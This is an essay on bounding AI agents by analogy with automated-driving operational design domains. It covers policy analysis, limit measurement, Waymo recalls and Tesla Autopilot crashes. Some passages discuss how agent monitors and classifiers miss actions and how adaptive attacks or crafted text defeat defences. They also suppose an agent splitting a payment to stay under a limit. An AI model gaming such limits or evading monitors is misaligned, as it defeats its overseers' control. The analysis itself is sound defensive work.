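An ODD describes what a system can handle, so others can compare it with what a place requires. ASAM demonstrates this in the concept paper with an imagined city and vehicle. ISO would call the city's "ODD" a target operational domain (TOD).

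| Attribute | In the city | In the vehicle's ODD | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Up to 60 km/h | Up to 50 km/h | None |
| Traffic density | Low, medium, high | Low, medium | High density |
| Road users | No lorries | No cyclists | Cyclists |
| Weather | Sun, fog, rain, snow | Sun, rain | Fog and snow |

ASAM concludes that the vehicle may not enter the city under automated driving. The comparison still shows the manufacturer which abilities to add and the city which restrictions would make the vehicle acceptable. The city might admit the vehicle only on clear days, on streets without cyclists or dense traffic.

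If T is the set of conditions in the city and O is the set of conditions in the vehicle's ODD, the vehicle is suitable when T ⊆ O. The gap is everything in T that is not in O. A solver can check for a gap by searching for a situation that satisfies T ∧ ¬O. If it finds none, the ODD covers all of the city's conditions.

The row on speed shows why a program needs more than matching names. The city's figure of 60 is the speed of the surrounding traffic, while the vehicle's figure of 50 is its own top speed. The vehicle can still use the street if it can cope with faster traffic. ASAM points out that the answer would change on a road with a legal minimum, such as a motorway open only to vehicles capable of 60 km/h. A taxonomy therefore has to distinguish "traffic speed" from "own speed", or the comparison will produce false gaps and miss real ones.

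ASAM made this comparison by hand and appears to have missed slip roads and motorway exits, which are in the city's tree but not in the vehicle's or on the list of differences. Software would have found these differences, which are also gaps if the vehicle's ODD is restrictive.

The concept paper also describes how to combine ODDs. One ODD covers motorways at up to 130 km/h in sunshine, and another covers urban roads at up to 50 km/h in sun or rain. Their union applies each ODD's speed and weather limits only to its own type of road, so the vehicle may drive in rain only on urban roads. Merging the lists of roads, speeds and weather separately would allow 130 km/h on an urban road in rain.

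Engineers could also measure how much two ODDs differ. In ASAM's example, one system can operate on 20% more kilometres of German road than another. Engineers can weight each condition by how often it occurs, so that snow counts for little in a country that rarely has any. An ODD that is large by this measure could still exclude the street where a particular passenger lives.

The information about places needed for this comparison is starting to appear in forms that vehicles can use. NDS Association's *NDS.Live Specification* (2026) describes map data that helps an automated driving system follow a region's legal and environmental limits along its intended path. Authorities have so far had a smaller part in OpenODD than manufacturers and their suppliers. Oxfordshire County Council joined ASAM's project in 2022 but is not on the published list of the standard's authors.

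### What policy analysis can compare

Cedar offers part of the same ability. Classmethod's *[Update] Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Policy now supports Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2026) notes that Cedar supports analysis through automated reasoning. An analyser can translate policies into logic, much as VeriODD does with ODDs, and search all possible requests instead of a sample.

This would have caught the mistake in the shop's refund rule. The owner can use the solver to search for a request that the policy permits even though the number of days since delivery is negative. It would return an example, such as a £35 refund on an order due in three days. She has to think of this question first, but a standard set of questions about negative numbers and empty values would catch many such mistakes.

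Searching for such requests is even more useful for checking changes to a policy. Suppose the owner adds a policy that lets regular customers have refunds for up to 60 days, but forgets to repeat the £100 limit. "Permit" policies combine with "or", so the old limit does not apply to requests that match the new policy. A search for requests that the new version permits and the old one denied, P_new ∧ ¬P_old, would find a £4,000 refund to a regular customer. Someone reading only the new policy might miss the problem, because every line in it looks reasonable.

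She could also compare her policy with the work she wants done. If T is the set of requests she expects, then T ∧ ¬P finds tasks the policy would block, such as a refund for a £120 kettle, and P ∧ ¬T finds authority the agent doesn't need. Xu's comparison of scopes with tasks uses the same idea. T is hard to write because a shop can list the refunds it expects much more easily than everything customers might ask for.

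AgentCore has a simpler way to do some of this. The owner can set its policy engine to log decisions without enforcing them, which AWS recommends for testing a policy before it goes live. After a month, she would know which real refunds her policy would have refused, without having to describe the shop's work in advance. The log covers only requests the agent made, so it may contain no example of a rare fraud.

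These methods compare what the owner permits with what she wants, both of which come from her, so they don't replace the comparison between a vehicle and a city. For an agent, the supplier of the model or the harness would provide the counterpart of the vehicle's ODD, listing the languages, document types and kinds of request on which it had tested the agent. Before signing a contract, a buyer could then check what in her own mailbox the list didn't cover. Suppliers and buyers would need a common taxonomy. Vehicle engineers took years to agree on theirs, and it still varies from company to company. This comparison seems the idea most worth borrowing from OpenODD, because existing policy languages already handle the individual limits well.

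### Policies written by a model

Few shop owners will write Cedar themselves, so several services use a language model to translate the owners' rules. AWS's translator for Dogwood first splits a document into single rules and sets aside those the language cannot express. It then translates the rest, using the names and inputs of the agent's actual tools. Finally, a compiler checks the result and returns any errors to the model, which retries a limited number of times.

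Setting rules aside early is sensible because a model that tried to translate "use sound professional judgment" might produce a valid policy that enforced something else, and the owner would wrongly think she was protected.

The compiler can check that a policy has correct syntax and mentions only tools that exist but not, as AWS acknowledges, that it means what its author intended. For example, "more than three refunds" and "at least three refunds" both compile, but only the second covers exactly three. A rule that caps the money an agent has "transferred" might or might not count failed attempts. AWS therefore advises authors to specify such details and to compare each policy with the sentence it came from.

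In one AWS example, a sentence allows refunds only during business hours and only up to $2,500, and the translator produces a "permit" with both conditions. This is correct as long as no other policy permits refunds. If a colleague later adds a "permit" for refunds by the night team, those limits no longer hold, even though the first policy is unchanged. A "forbid" for every refund outside the limits would preserve them but also block the night team, and the translator cannot determine which result the company wants.

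AWS gives no accuracy figures for its translator. *AgentSpec* reports some for rules written by OpenAI's o1, a 2024 model. For household robots, about 96% of the actions the rules flagged were hazardous, but the rules caught only 71% of the hazards. They identified 87% of risky code and kept automated vehicles from breaking traffic laws in five of eight scenarios. Newer models probably do better, but they still cannot reliably guess a fact they haven't been given, such as the hotel name that was wrong in one of Sapien's policies.

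In the robot results, o1 missed hazards far more often than it raised false alarms. Saltzer and Schroeder's case for fail-safe defaults therefore also applies to a model's draft, which is safer as a list of narrow permissions than as a list of prohibitions. The owner can also test the draft on a few cases whose answers she already knows, such as refunds of £100 and £100.01, an order delivered 31 days ago, and a kettle the courier has not yet delivered.

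## Whether each limit can be measured while the system runs

The shop's owner can have her harness refuse any refund above £100, because the amount is a number in the tool call. She could also write a policy that permits refunds only to honest customers. Cedar could evaluate that policy if each request included a fact called "customer is honest", but some program would have to determine whether the customer is honest before every refund.

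### Definition, procedure and a timely value

A system can enforce a limit while it runs only if the limit has an objective definition and a measurement procedure, and the measured value arrives in time. A definition is objective if two people who know all the facts will agree on whether the system is inside the limit. The procedure specifies which instrument to read, where, and over what period. The owner's five-second limit on payment response time is objective and easy to measure with a clock, but the harness can measure the response time only after sending the payment, which is too late to decide whether to send it.

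ISO requires whoever specifies an operational design domain (ODD) to provide "the objective measurement" for every attribute. It also expects the automated driving system to have the attributes' values in near real time, so that it can compare the current operational domain with the ODD. But the standard doesn't cover basic test procedures or monitoring requirements, so the manufacturer decides how accurate and how recent a reading must be.

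Khastgir's 2020 specification has the same gap, since one clause requires the ADS to monitor the ODD attributes while it drives and another excludes monitoring requirements. BSI's newer guide lists support for monitoring among its subjects but repeats the exclusion. It may be reasonable to leave this open, because a rule written for one set of sensors may not suit another. Engineers still need clear criteria for detecting, during a trip, that the vehicle is unintentionally leaving its ODD, and ASAM's concept paper lists this among its users' needs.

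### Rain at the gauge and rain at the car

Rainfall has a unit, but a limit such as the Capri shuttle's 10 mm/h is ambiguous unless it also states the averaging period and area, as Khastgir requires. Suppose it rains at 4 mm/h for 50 seconds and then at 40 mm/h for ten seconds. The average for the minute is (50 × 4 + 10 × 40) / 60 = 10 mm/h. A shuttle that uses one-minute averages is still within its limit, although its sensors were just exposed to rain at four times that rate.

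Averaging over an area has a similar effect. If rain falls at 50 mm/h on a tenth of a radar square and the rest stays dry, the radar reports 5 mm/h. Khastgir warns that rain at the vehicle's position may be much heavier than the reported rate. He suggests also stating the type of rain, which indicates how patchy it is, how quickly it starts and how large its drops are.

One of ASAM's examples defines heavy rain as more than 5 mm/h with drops over 1 mm across. Drop size matters because the same amount of rain can fall as many small drops or a few large ones. Including drop size probably brings the definition closer to what impairs a sensor, but the vehicle then needs a way to measure it.

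Even test facilities that make their own rain often miss the rate they set. Xia, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *From Nominal Intensity to Equivalent Rainfall*, cite measurements at two of them:

| Facility | Rate set (mm/h) | Average measured (mm/h) |
|---|---|---|
| CARISSMA | 10 | 8.7 |
| CARISSMA | 25 | 17.4 |
| CARISSMA | 50 | 31.2 |
| PAVIN | 17 | 19 |
| PAVIN | 50 | 39 |
| PAVIN | 101 | 83 |
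| PAVIN | 175 | 139 |

If a manufacturer passed a test at CARISSMA's 50 mm/h rain setting and wrote 50 mm/h into its ODD, its evidence would cover rain only up to about 31 mm/h. Xia and colleagues also measured the rain at 45 points in a 2.4 by 7.2 metre artificial rain area and found that it varied from point to point at a single setting. Their two preferred test paths were equivalent to about 11.5 and 8.3 mm/h of real rain, so a 10 mm/h limit would exclude the first and admit the second.

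A sensor's performance doesn't always fall as the rainfall rate rises, either. In an experiment by Montalban and colleagues that the paper cites, lidar (which measures distance with laser light) registered fewer points on its target as the rain increased, but the number partly recovered at 120 mm/h, probably because a different arrangement of nozzles made different drops.

It may therefore be better to define some limits by how well the sensors work. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) describes a method that looks for the conditions in which an object detector worked reliably on its training data, writes them as an ODD that people can read, and monitors the detector during operation. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026), which is about landing aircraft by camera, warns that the ODD of a whole system does not always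 match the range of data that suits its learned parts. For example, an aircraft could land in approved weather while its camera produces images unlike any in the training set.

The same paper says that engineers mostly use machine learning because they cannot fully specify the domain. Likewise, the refund agent's owner needs a language model to read her customers' emails largely because she cannot list every email they might write.

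### Why snow has no rate

In the 2020 specification, Khastgir grades snow by how far a person can see rather than by snowfall rate, provided that snow alone is affecting the view. Snow is light if visibility exceeds 1 km, moderate from 500 metres to 1 km, and heavy below 500 metres. He explains that snowfall rates are hard to measure directly, and that the harm may depend more on how fast snow builds up on surfaces.

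A safety operator can apply this visibility scale by looking out of the window, but a driverless shuttle has to estimate what a person would see and decide whether snow or dusk is hiding the far end of the street. Khastgir adds, in a note on airborne particles, that visibility applies directly only to sensors that use the wavelengths people see. Radar and most lidar use other wavelengths.

For fog he suggests a more exact quantity, the meteorological optical range. This is the distance over which the air reduces a standard beam of light to 5% of its strength. If the share of light left after x metres is e^(−σx), where σ measures how quickly the air absorbs or scatters light, the range is ln 20 / σ, or about 3/σ. At a range of 500 metres, about 55% of the light from a pedestrian 100 metres away reaches the camera. An instrument can measure the range without human judgement, though the value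 again describes visible light.

### How well vehicles detect an exit

*Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025) presents a safety argument for automated lorries that may use motorways and slip roads except in heavy snowfall. To respond to an exit from the ODD, the lorry has to determine the value of each attribute correctly, recognise from those values that it is outside its ODD, and act on the result. The paper suggests tracking how often lorries in service fail to detect snowfall. If they miss heavy snow too often, the manufacturer may have to change the sensors or narrow the ODD. The paper gives no measured rates, and a manufacturer could calculate one only with an independent record of when the snow was heavy.

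Two recalls by Waymo, which runs robotaxis in several American cities, show failures at different steps. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes an empty Waymo car that came to a flooded stretch of a 40 mph road on 20 April. The car correctly detected that the water might be too deep to cross, but responded badly by driving on at reduced speed.

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which covers the other recall, lists six events in April in which cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into freeway construction zones. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction. Waymo attributed this to cars giving too much priority to avoiding other hazards, failing to recognise the construction zone, or both. It did not state whether construction zones were outside its ODD, so these may have been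 driving errors inside the ODD. Either way, a car that does not recognise a construction zone cannot apply any limit that refers to one.

Waymo updated its software in June to recognise construction zones better and to slow down when the car detects that it may be in one. The update probably did not solve the problem. Rivers (2026) reported in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* that on 30 November the company recalled all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles after some entered closed freeway lanes and others failed to stay stopped for police hand signals.

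These recalls show that a well-equipped fleet can miss a condition that people have marked with signs and cones. They can't be used to calculate a detection rate, because the filings include only the closures that cars missed.

### What the harness can observe

A harness can observe some attributes more accurately than a car can. The agent's requests reach the harness as text in a fixed format, so it can read the amount of a £35 refund without measurement error. Measuring other attributes depends on someone else's records or on a judgement about what a piece of text means.

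| Attribute | How the harness gets it | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Tool name | Reads it exactly | One tool may do many jobs |
| Refund amount | Reads it exactly | The unit may be pounds or pence |
| Web domain | Reads it exactly | Strangers may write on a trusted domain |
| Time since the task began | Reads it exactly | Little |
| Age of the order | Looks it up in the database | The courier may have recorded a delivery that never arrived |
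| Task type | A classifier or the agent infers it | One email may contain two tasks |
| Stakes | A classifier or the agent infers them | A cheap, polite reply may admit legal liability |
| User's intent | A classifier or the agent infers it | The user may be vague, or lying |
| Trustworthiness of content | A classifier or the agent infers it | An attacker may write text to pass the check |

A harness can read a request exactly but may be unable to predict its effect, for example when a shell command runs a script.

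The trustworthiness of text is partly observable. The harness can't verify whether an email is true, but it can detect that the text came from the mailbox rather than the order database. A limit on the source of text is therefore much easier to measure than a limit on its truthfulness.

The agent can report the inferred attributes with little extra computation, since it has already read the email. But if a customer's message has misled the agent into treating a £90 refund as routine, the agent will probably also label the task "routine". A separate classifier may avoid that mistake, particularly if it does not read the agent's explanation.

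### How often the inferred values are wrong

In an early test, Anthropic's classifier for Claude Code missed nine of 52 actions (17%), so the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. The later experiment with paid testers found a lower rate of 11%, but the difference may be due to chance.

Most of the classifier's misses that Anthropic examined were about consent. The danger was visible in the command, but the classifier had to infer from the conversation whether the user had agreed to it.

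Yang and colleagues' scenarios showed that some models also misjudge how much authority a task needs. In the *AgentSpec* tests, the rules that o1 wrote for household robots missed 29% of the hazards. These tests differ too much to rank the methods, but together they suggest that an owner should expect an inferred limit to fail in at least a few percent of cases, and often more.

Even that may be optimistic when an attacker is involved, because an attacker, unlike rain, can adapt to avoid detection. *The Attacker Moves Second* found that adapted attacks easily defeated the defences it tested.

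### How many alarms are right

A monitor with low error rates can still produce mostly false alarms if real violations are rare. Suppose 1 action in 1,000 is out of bounds, and a monitor catches 95% of those while raising a false alarm on 1% of the rest. Out of 100,000 actions, it flags 95 of the 100 that are out of bounds and 999 of the 99,900 that are legitimate. Only about 9% of its 1,094 alarms are correct.

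In general, if b is the share of actions that are out of bounds, s the share of those that the monitor catches, and f its false alarm rate, the share of alarms that are right is

s·b / (s·b + f·(1 − b))

The second monitor in this table uses the rates from Anthropic's early test, 83% caught and 0.4% false alarms:

| Actions out of bounds | Alarms right, 95% caught and 1% false | Alarms right, 83% caught and 0.4% false |
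|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 49% | 68% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9% | 17% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.9% | 2% |

The monitor that misses more violations also raises fewer false alarms, so its alarms are more likely to be correct. Catching every violation would barely raise the share of correct alarms above 9%. For half the alarms to be correct at a violation rate of 1 in 1,000, the false alarm rate would have to fall from 1% to just under 0.1%.

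Whether this matters depends on the number of calls. If the shop's agent makes 1,000 tool calls a day, the first monitor raises about eleven alarms, and the owner can read all eleven to find the real one. A company whose agents make a million calls a day would get about 11,000 alarms. The chance of a false alarm also grows with the length of a task. If false alarms are independent, a coding session of 200 legitimate calls has an 87% chance of at least one with the first monitor (1 − 0.99²⁰⁰) and a 55% chance with the second.

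An owner can raise the share of alarms that are correct by applying exact limits before the classifier. Suppose dishonest customers want refunds above £50, and 1 in 50 of those refunds is out of bounds. If the harness sends only these to the first monitor, about 66% of its alarms will be correct. Nobody then checks the smaller refunds for dishonesty, but each can cost the shop at most £50.

### A sharp boundary and an uncertain reading

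ASAM's concept paper requires the boundary of an ODD to be binary, so a statement that given conditions fall inside it is either true or false. Software can combine such statements with "and", "or" and "not" to merge ODDs or to compare a vehicle's ODD with the conditions in a city.

Even a precisely defined limit may be measured imprecisely. Suppose a shuttle's limit is 10 mm/h of rain, and its rain sensor can be wrong by 20% in either direction. Rain at the limit might read as 8 mm/h, so a cautious manufacturer would treat any reading of 8 or more as outside the ODD. But the sensor might also read 8 when the true rate is only 6.7, so this inaccuracy would sometimes make the shuttle stop in rain it can handle. Rain that hovers around 8 mm/h would also make the shuttle switch repeatedly between inside and outside the ODD, unless it required a lower reading, say 6, before it resumed normal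 driving.

A classifier's score raises the same problem. Under AWS's policy against Social Security numbers, a filing that scores 0.19 passes and one that scores 0.20 does not. The tool call either runs or doesn't, so the harness needs a threshold somewhere, and the costs of the two mistakes should determine it. Let p be the probability that a refund is improper, M the cost of paying an improper refund, and D the cost of holding up a proper one. Holding the refund is cheaper on average when

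p·M > (1 − p)·D, or p > D / (M + D)

For the £35 kettle, if a delay costs about £2 in the owner's time and the customer's patience, the threshold is 2/37, or about 5%. This assumes that a score of 0.05 means a 5% chance, and classifiers often need adjustment on real cases before that is true. At a threshold this low, most held refunds will be proper.

A binary boundary suits the exact attributes well, since £100.01 is unambiguously over £100. For inferred attributes, the harness should keep the score as well as the verdict. Otherwise, an owner reviewing the log cannot tell a near miss from a clear case, or work out how a different threshold would have changed the verdicts.

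### Replacing what nobody can observe

When a system cannot measure what its designers care about, they can limit something observable that tends to go with it. After the flood in April, Waymo used weather controls and map changes to exclude conditions with a higher risk of flooding on fast roads from its approved scope of operation. This kept the cars away from times and places where deep water was likely, so they no longer had to judge its depth. NHTSA records this as an interim remedy.

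The substitute suspends service on roads that turn out to be dry, and it misses a flood from a burst water main on a sunny day. It also did not prevent trouble in November, when several robotaxis could not get through flooded streets in San Francisco and caused traffic jams (Campbell, 2026, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*). The substitute was aimed at higher-speed roads, so it may not have applied to those streets.

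The shop's envelope already relies on substitutes. The owner cares about honesty, and the harness checks for an order on record, the card that paid and an amount up to £100. She could similarly use the amount as a substitute for stakes, and the source of a text as a substitute for its trustworthiness. Each of these loses something:

| What the owner cares about | Observable substitute | What it lets through | What it wrongly stops |
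|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty | Order on record, original card | A real customer who lies about a crack | An honest person whose card has expired |
| Stakes | Amount of money | A free email that admits liability | A routine refund on an expensive kettle |
| Trustworthy text | Text from the shop's own database | A customer's lie that staff copied into the record | A true statement in an email |

People can also learn what a substitute is and work around it, whereas a flood doesn't respond to the limits set for a vehicle. If word spreads that the shop refunds anything up to £100 without question, a dishonest customer who wants £180 can claim for two items at £90 each. An agent under pressure to finish a task might split a payment to stay under a limit. The owner therefore has to recheck her substitutes against real outcomes, for instance by investigating a random sample of the refunds that passed.

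Even so, a substitute with known gaps is often better than a direct limit that depends on a guess. An order record does not prove honesty, but the harness reads it the same way every time, and the owner can work out the most she could lose by relying on it.

### Seeing the boundary in advance

ISO wants the ADS to forecast an approaching ODD boundary early enough to slow down, hand over control or stop. The time available depends partly on how the ADS measures the attribute, because averaging over a longer period reduces noise but delays the warning. Suppose rain is getting heavier by 1 mm/h every minute. An average over the past minute lags by about half a minute, so a reading of 6 mm/h means the current rate is 6.5 mm/h. An average over the past ten minutes lags by five minutes, so the same reading means the current rate is already 11 mm/h.

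Forecasts can also come from outside the vehicle. ASAM's list of users includes a road operator who wants to warn vehicles before they choose a route likely to exceed their ODD. Khastgir notes that some systems receive ODD attribute values from external sensors, and that the quality and delay of the data then affect safety.

Waymo paused service in November once after cars were already stuck and once ahead of forecast storms. It suspended its Bay Area service on 18 November amid heavy rain and local flooding, according to CBS News' *Bay Area Waymo robotaxi service suspended amid storm, flooding* (2026). Five days later it announced a pause ahead of the storms forecast for Thanksgiving, according to ABC News' *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area* (2026). In the second case, the company rather than the individual car forecast the exit from the operational design domain.

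Some of an agent's limits are easy to forecast. The harness can warn the owner when refunds reach £400 of the £500 daily limit, or when an order is on day 29 of 30. Her rule that at least ten calls must remain under the supplier's rate limit already provides a buffer, because a refund takes four calls and the agent can finish one it has started. Suppliers also announce maintenance and new interface versions, as road authorities announce closures.

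Other boundaries are crossed without warning. The agent can go from reading an order to emailing a stranger in a single call, which leaves the harness no intermediate steps to extrapolate from. A hostile email also has no early signs comparable to the darkening clouds before rain. Predicting the agent's next action from its written reasoning might help, but the harness would again be relying on the agent's own account as evidence.

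An agent needs a forecast less than a car does, though, because the harness can hold a call until a check finishes, while a car at 100 km/h travels about 28 metres every second its computer spends deciding. Most of the agent's work can wait, so for limits on single actions, a check immediately before the call is early enough.

This fails when stopping halfway does damage. Suppose the owner asks the agent to move 300 customer records to a new database and delete the old copies, and its access expires after record 140. Every call until then was inside the envelope, but the shop's customer records are now split between two systems. Before the first call, the harness could compare the whole job with the remaining time, access and rate limit, but only if the agent's plan is fairly complete at the start, and many plans depend on what the first few calls return. It is safer to copy all the records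 first, check them, and then delete the old ones, so that an unexpected exit during the copying wastes only time.

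## Tesla Autopilot and limits that were stated but not enforced

A measurable limit protects people only if the system acts on the measurement. Tesla's Autopilot could usually determine what kind of road it was on, and its manual described the roads it was meant for, but drivers could switch it on elsewhere. Federal investigators examined three fatal Autopilot crashes between 2016 and 2019, and two happened on roads that did not fit the manual's description.

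Autopilot combines Traffic-Aware Cruise Control, which keeps a set speed and slows for the vehicle ahead, with Autosteer, which keeps the car in its lane. The combination is a Level 2 system, so the driver must watch the road at all times and take over when necessary, even if the car gives no warning.

Khastgir's note that "drivers should not be able to activate" a Level 1 or 2 feature outside its ODD is only informative, so a manufacturer can ignore it and still comply with the specification. BSI published the note in August 2020, after these crashes.

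### What the car checked

Tesla wrote in its 2016 Model S manual that Autosteer was only for "highways and limited-access roads". Vehicles enter and leave limited-access roads by ramps, so these roads have no crossroads or driveways. *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017), a report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), calls warnings like the one in the manual "soft constraints" and the limits that the car itself applied "hard constraints". The NTSB is an independent agency that investigates accidents and makes recommendations, but it cannot order manufacturers to act.

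| Condition | What the 2016 car did |
|---|---|
| Driver's seat belt unfastened | Refused to start Autopilot |
| No visible lane markings | Refused to start Autosteer |
| Speed limit unknown | Capped the cruising speed at 45 mph |
| Road with no central divider | Capped the speed at 5 mph over the limit |
| No hands on the wheel | Gave warnings, then slowed to a stop |
| Road with junctions and driveways | Nothing, since the limit was only in the manual |

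The car worked out the type of road from GPS, commercial map data and a camera that read speed signs. Tesla was already using road type to limit speed, and could also have used it to decide whether Autopilot would start.

### Williston, 2016

On 7 May 2016, a Model S was travelling on Autopilot along US-27A near Williston, Florida, when an oncoming lorry turned left across its path. Neither the driver nor Autopilot braked. The car hit the trailer at 74 mph and passed underneath, which tore off its roof and killed the driver.

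US-27A has a central reservation, but side roads cross it, so it was not a limited-access road. The car's software nevertheless classed it as a "preferred" road and would have allowed up to 90 mph there. The distinction mattered because Level 2 systems of the time could not reliably detect vehicles crossing their path. Following Tesla's limit on road type would have reduced the risk from this weakness, since lorries don't normally turn across a road that vehicles enter and leave only by ramps.

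The driver was also paying little attention. Autopilot was on for 37 minutes of his 41-minute trip, and the car detected his hands on the wheel for a total of 25 seconds. It showed him seven visual warnings and sounded a chime after six of them. Touching the wheel was enough to restart the sequence. The NTSB calculated that the two drivers could have had up to 10.4 seconds to see and respond to each other. It attributed the crash to the lorry driver's failure to give way and the car driver's inattention, and named Autopilot's design as a contributing factor.

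The Board asked Tesla and five other carmakers to restrict their Level 2 systems to the conditions they were designed for. Separately, it asked them to find better ways to sense whether the driver was engaged. It also asked the regulator, NHTSA, to develop a method for verifying that carmakers had built in the restrictions.

Tesla had already updated Autopilot in September 2016. The new version warned most drivers sooner. If a driver ignored three warnings, Autosteer became unavailable for an hour or until the driver restarted the car. Road type now affected when the warnings came, but drivers could still use Autopilot on any road with adequate lane markings.

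NHTSA closed its first inquiry in January 2017 without finding a defect. It later declined to develop the verification method. According to NTSB's *2021 Comments to NHTSA Framework for ADS Safety ANPRM* (2021), NHTSA promised to use its enforcement powers if it found incidents in which a system "did not perform as designed". That test would not cover the problem at Williston, because Tesla had designed Autopilot to work on roads where its manual advised against using it.

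### Mountain View, 2018

On 23 March 2018, a Model X on Autopilot was approaching an exit on US-101 in Mountain View, California, when it steered out of its lane into the paved triangle between the main road and the exit ramp. It hit a damaged crash barrier at about 71 mph, and the driver died. NTSB's *Collision Between a Sport Utility Vehicle Operating With Partial Driving Automation* attributes the crash to Autopilot's limitations and to the driver's distraction, probably by a game on his phone. It also cites the car's ineffective monitoring of his engagement.

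A six-lane carriageway with a ramp exit seems to fit the manual's description, so a check on road type would probably have let Autopilot start. Better driver monitoring might have helped.

The Board nevertheless considered again where drivers could use Autopilot, because it reviewed its earlier cases as part of this investigation. According to SiliconANGLE (2020), the Board found that Tesla knew drivers were using Autopilot outside its ODD and still did not restrict it. The Board asked NHTSA to evaluate whether this posed an unreasonable risk.

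### Delray Beach, 2019

The crash in Delray Beach, Florida, on 1 March 2019 closely resembled the one at Williston. A lorry pulled out of a farm driveway and crossed US 441 at about 11 mph. A Model 3 on Autopilot hit its trailer at 69 mph without braking, and the driver died. The road had about 34 junctions and private driveways in five miles, according to Engadget's *NTSB criticizes Tesla Autopilot design in Model 3 crash report* (2020), so it was clearly outside the conditions Tesla had designed Autopilot for.

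NTSB's *Collision Between Car Operating with Partial Driving Automation and Truck-Tractor Semitrailer* again gives the probable cause as the lorry driver's failure to give way, combined with the car driver's inattention. This time, the Board listed Tesla's failure to limit Autopilot to suitable conditions as a contributing factor. It also listed NHTSA's failure to develop the verification method the Board had recommended in 2017.

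### Tesla's defence

Tesla told the Board that ODD limits do not apply to Level 2 systems such as Autopilot "because the driver determines the acceptable operating environment". The Board's chair, Jennifer Homendy, later wrote that Tesla had not officially responded to the 2017 recommendations, though the other five carmakers had, according to Transport Topics' *NTSB Wants Tesla to Limit Where Autopilot Can Operate*. Tesla may have explained its position to investigators without sending a formal reply.

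The defence is strong because the driver of a Level 2 car is supposed to be watching the road. She can see that a country road is empty, or that an approved motorway has roadworks today, so her judgement of a particular stretch may be better than one based on its map category. Conventional cruise control also leaves her to decide where to use it. If Autopilot helps attentive drivers, restricting it to motorways would remove that help on roads where driving is harder.

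US policy also gave Tesla some support. NHTSA's 2016 guidance applied the ODD mainly to Levels 3 to 5, and no federal standard required a limit on where Level 2 systems could be used.

However, the argument depends on the driver supervising and knowing what to look out for. The NTSB cites research showing that people are poor at monitoring automation and often misunderstand what these systems can do. A driver who sees a junction ahead can't tell that the software may fail to detect a lorry crossing it, while Tesla was in a much better position to know this.

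Tesla's view of who should be driving is reasonable. It is a weaker reason to omit a check when the driver switches Autopilot on, because she can still drive the car herself if the check keeps Autopilot off.

### NHTSA's investigation and the 2023 recall

NHTSA opened another investigation after Teslas on Autopilot hit vehicles at emergency scenes. It upgraded the investigation in June 2022 and closed it in April 2024. NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024) puts the number of vehicles covered at 2,031,220. Investigators reviewed 956 crashes reported up to the end of August 2023 and set aside 489, mostly because the data were insufficient, another vehicle was at fault or Autopilot was not in use. The other 467 fell into three groups:

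| Type of crash | Number | Main concern |
|---|---|---|
| The front of the car hit something in its path | 211 | Attention |
| The car lost grip, for example on a wet road | 145 | ODD, and also attention |
| The driver cancelled Autosteer, apparently by accident | 111 | Attention |

The last column is an interpretation of NHTSA's findings. The agency said the low-grip crashes happened in conditions outside Tesla's recommendations, which makes them the clearest ODD problem in the data. It did not publish a breakdown of the frontal crashes by whether the road was suitable, so some of those may belong under both headings. One example is a fatal crash in Warrenton, Virginia, in July 2023, when a Tesla hit a turning lorry on a rural highway with cross traffic.

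NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) has stronger evidence about attention. In 109 of the frontal crashes, investigators could estimate how long the hazard would have been visible to an attentive driver. The estimate was at least five seconds in 59 of them, and at least ten in 19. These drivers had met Tesla's requirements for showing they were engaged, so the requirements were too weak. Overall, the agency found at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable driver misuse apparently played a part.

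Tesla filed a recall covering all the vehicles on 12 December 2023. It disagreed with NHTSA's analysis, as Gizmodo reported, but agreed to add controls and alerts. The changes included larger warnings, closer monitoring just after a driver switches Autopilot on, and a one-week suspension of Autopilot for drivers who repeatedly ignore warnings.

The recall also addressed drivers' ability to use Autopilot away from highways. NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024) describes Tesla's remedy as stricter attention checks when the car approaches traffic controls on such roads. Tesla responded to an ODD problem by monitoring drivers more closely, but they could still turn on Autopilot on those roads.

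By January 2026, Tesla had applied the remedy to 2,007,492 vehicles, almost 99% of the total (NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026)). But NHTSA had doubts about whether the remedy worked, and opened a new inquiry on the day it closed the old one. The new inquiry covers, among other subjects, use in unsuitable environments (NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024)).

By then, NHTSA knew of 20 crashes in cars with the remedy installed, nine of them frontal. Its testers covered the cabin camera and found no difference between the old and new software in when the warnings began. One part of the remedy, a simpler way to switch Autopilot on and off, was optional for existing owners, who could reverse the change even while driving. The crashes show that all three types remained possible after the remedy, but 20 crashes among two million cars do not show that it failed, since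 it may have prevented others.

### The Benavides verdict

On 25 April 2019, eight weeks after the Delray Beach crash, George McGee was driving a Model S with Autopilot in Key Largo, Florida. He dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through a junction at about 62 mph and hit a parked SUV, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and severely injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

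In August 2025, a Miami jury found the driver primarily responsible but also held Tesla liable for $243 million, including $200 million in punitive damages. According to the law firm WSHB, which writes from the defence side, this was the first US verdict to hold Tesla liable for a wrongful death tied directly to Autopilot's operation. In a decision made public in February 2026, Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict, finding that the evidence "more than supports" it (Insurance Journal (2026)).

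The plaintiffs argued that the car was defective because it lacked a geofence to keep Autopilot off unsuitable roads, a camera to monitor the driver, and automatic braking for hazards outside the lane. The damages were for the crash as a whole, so it is hard to tell how much the missing geofence mattered to the jury.

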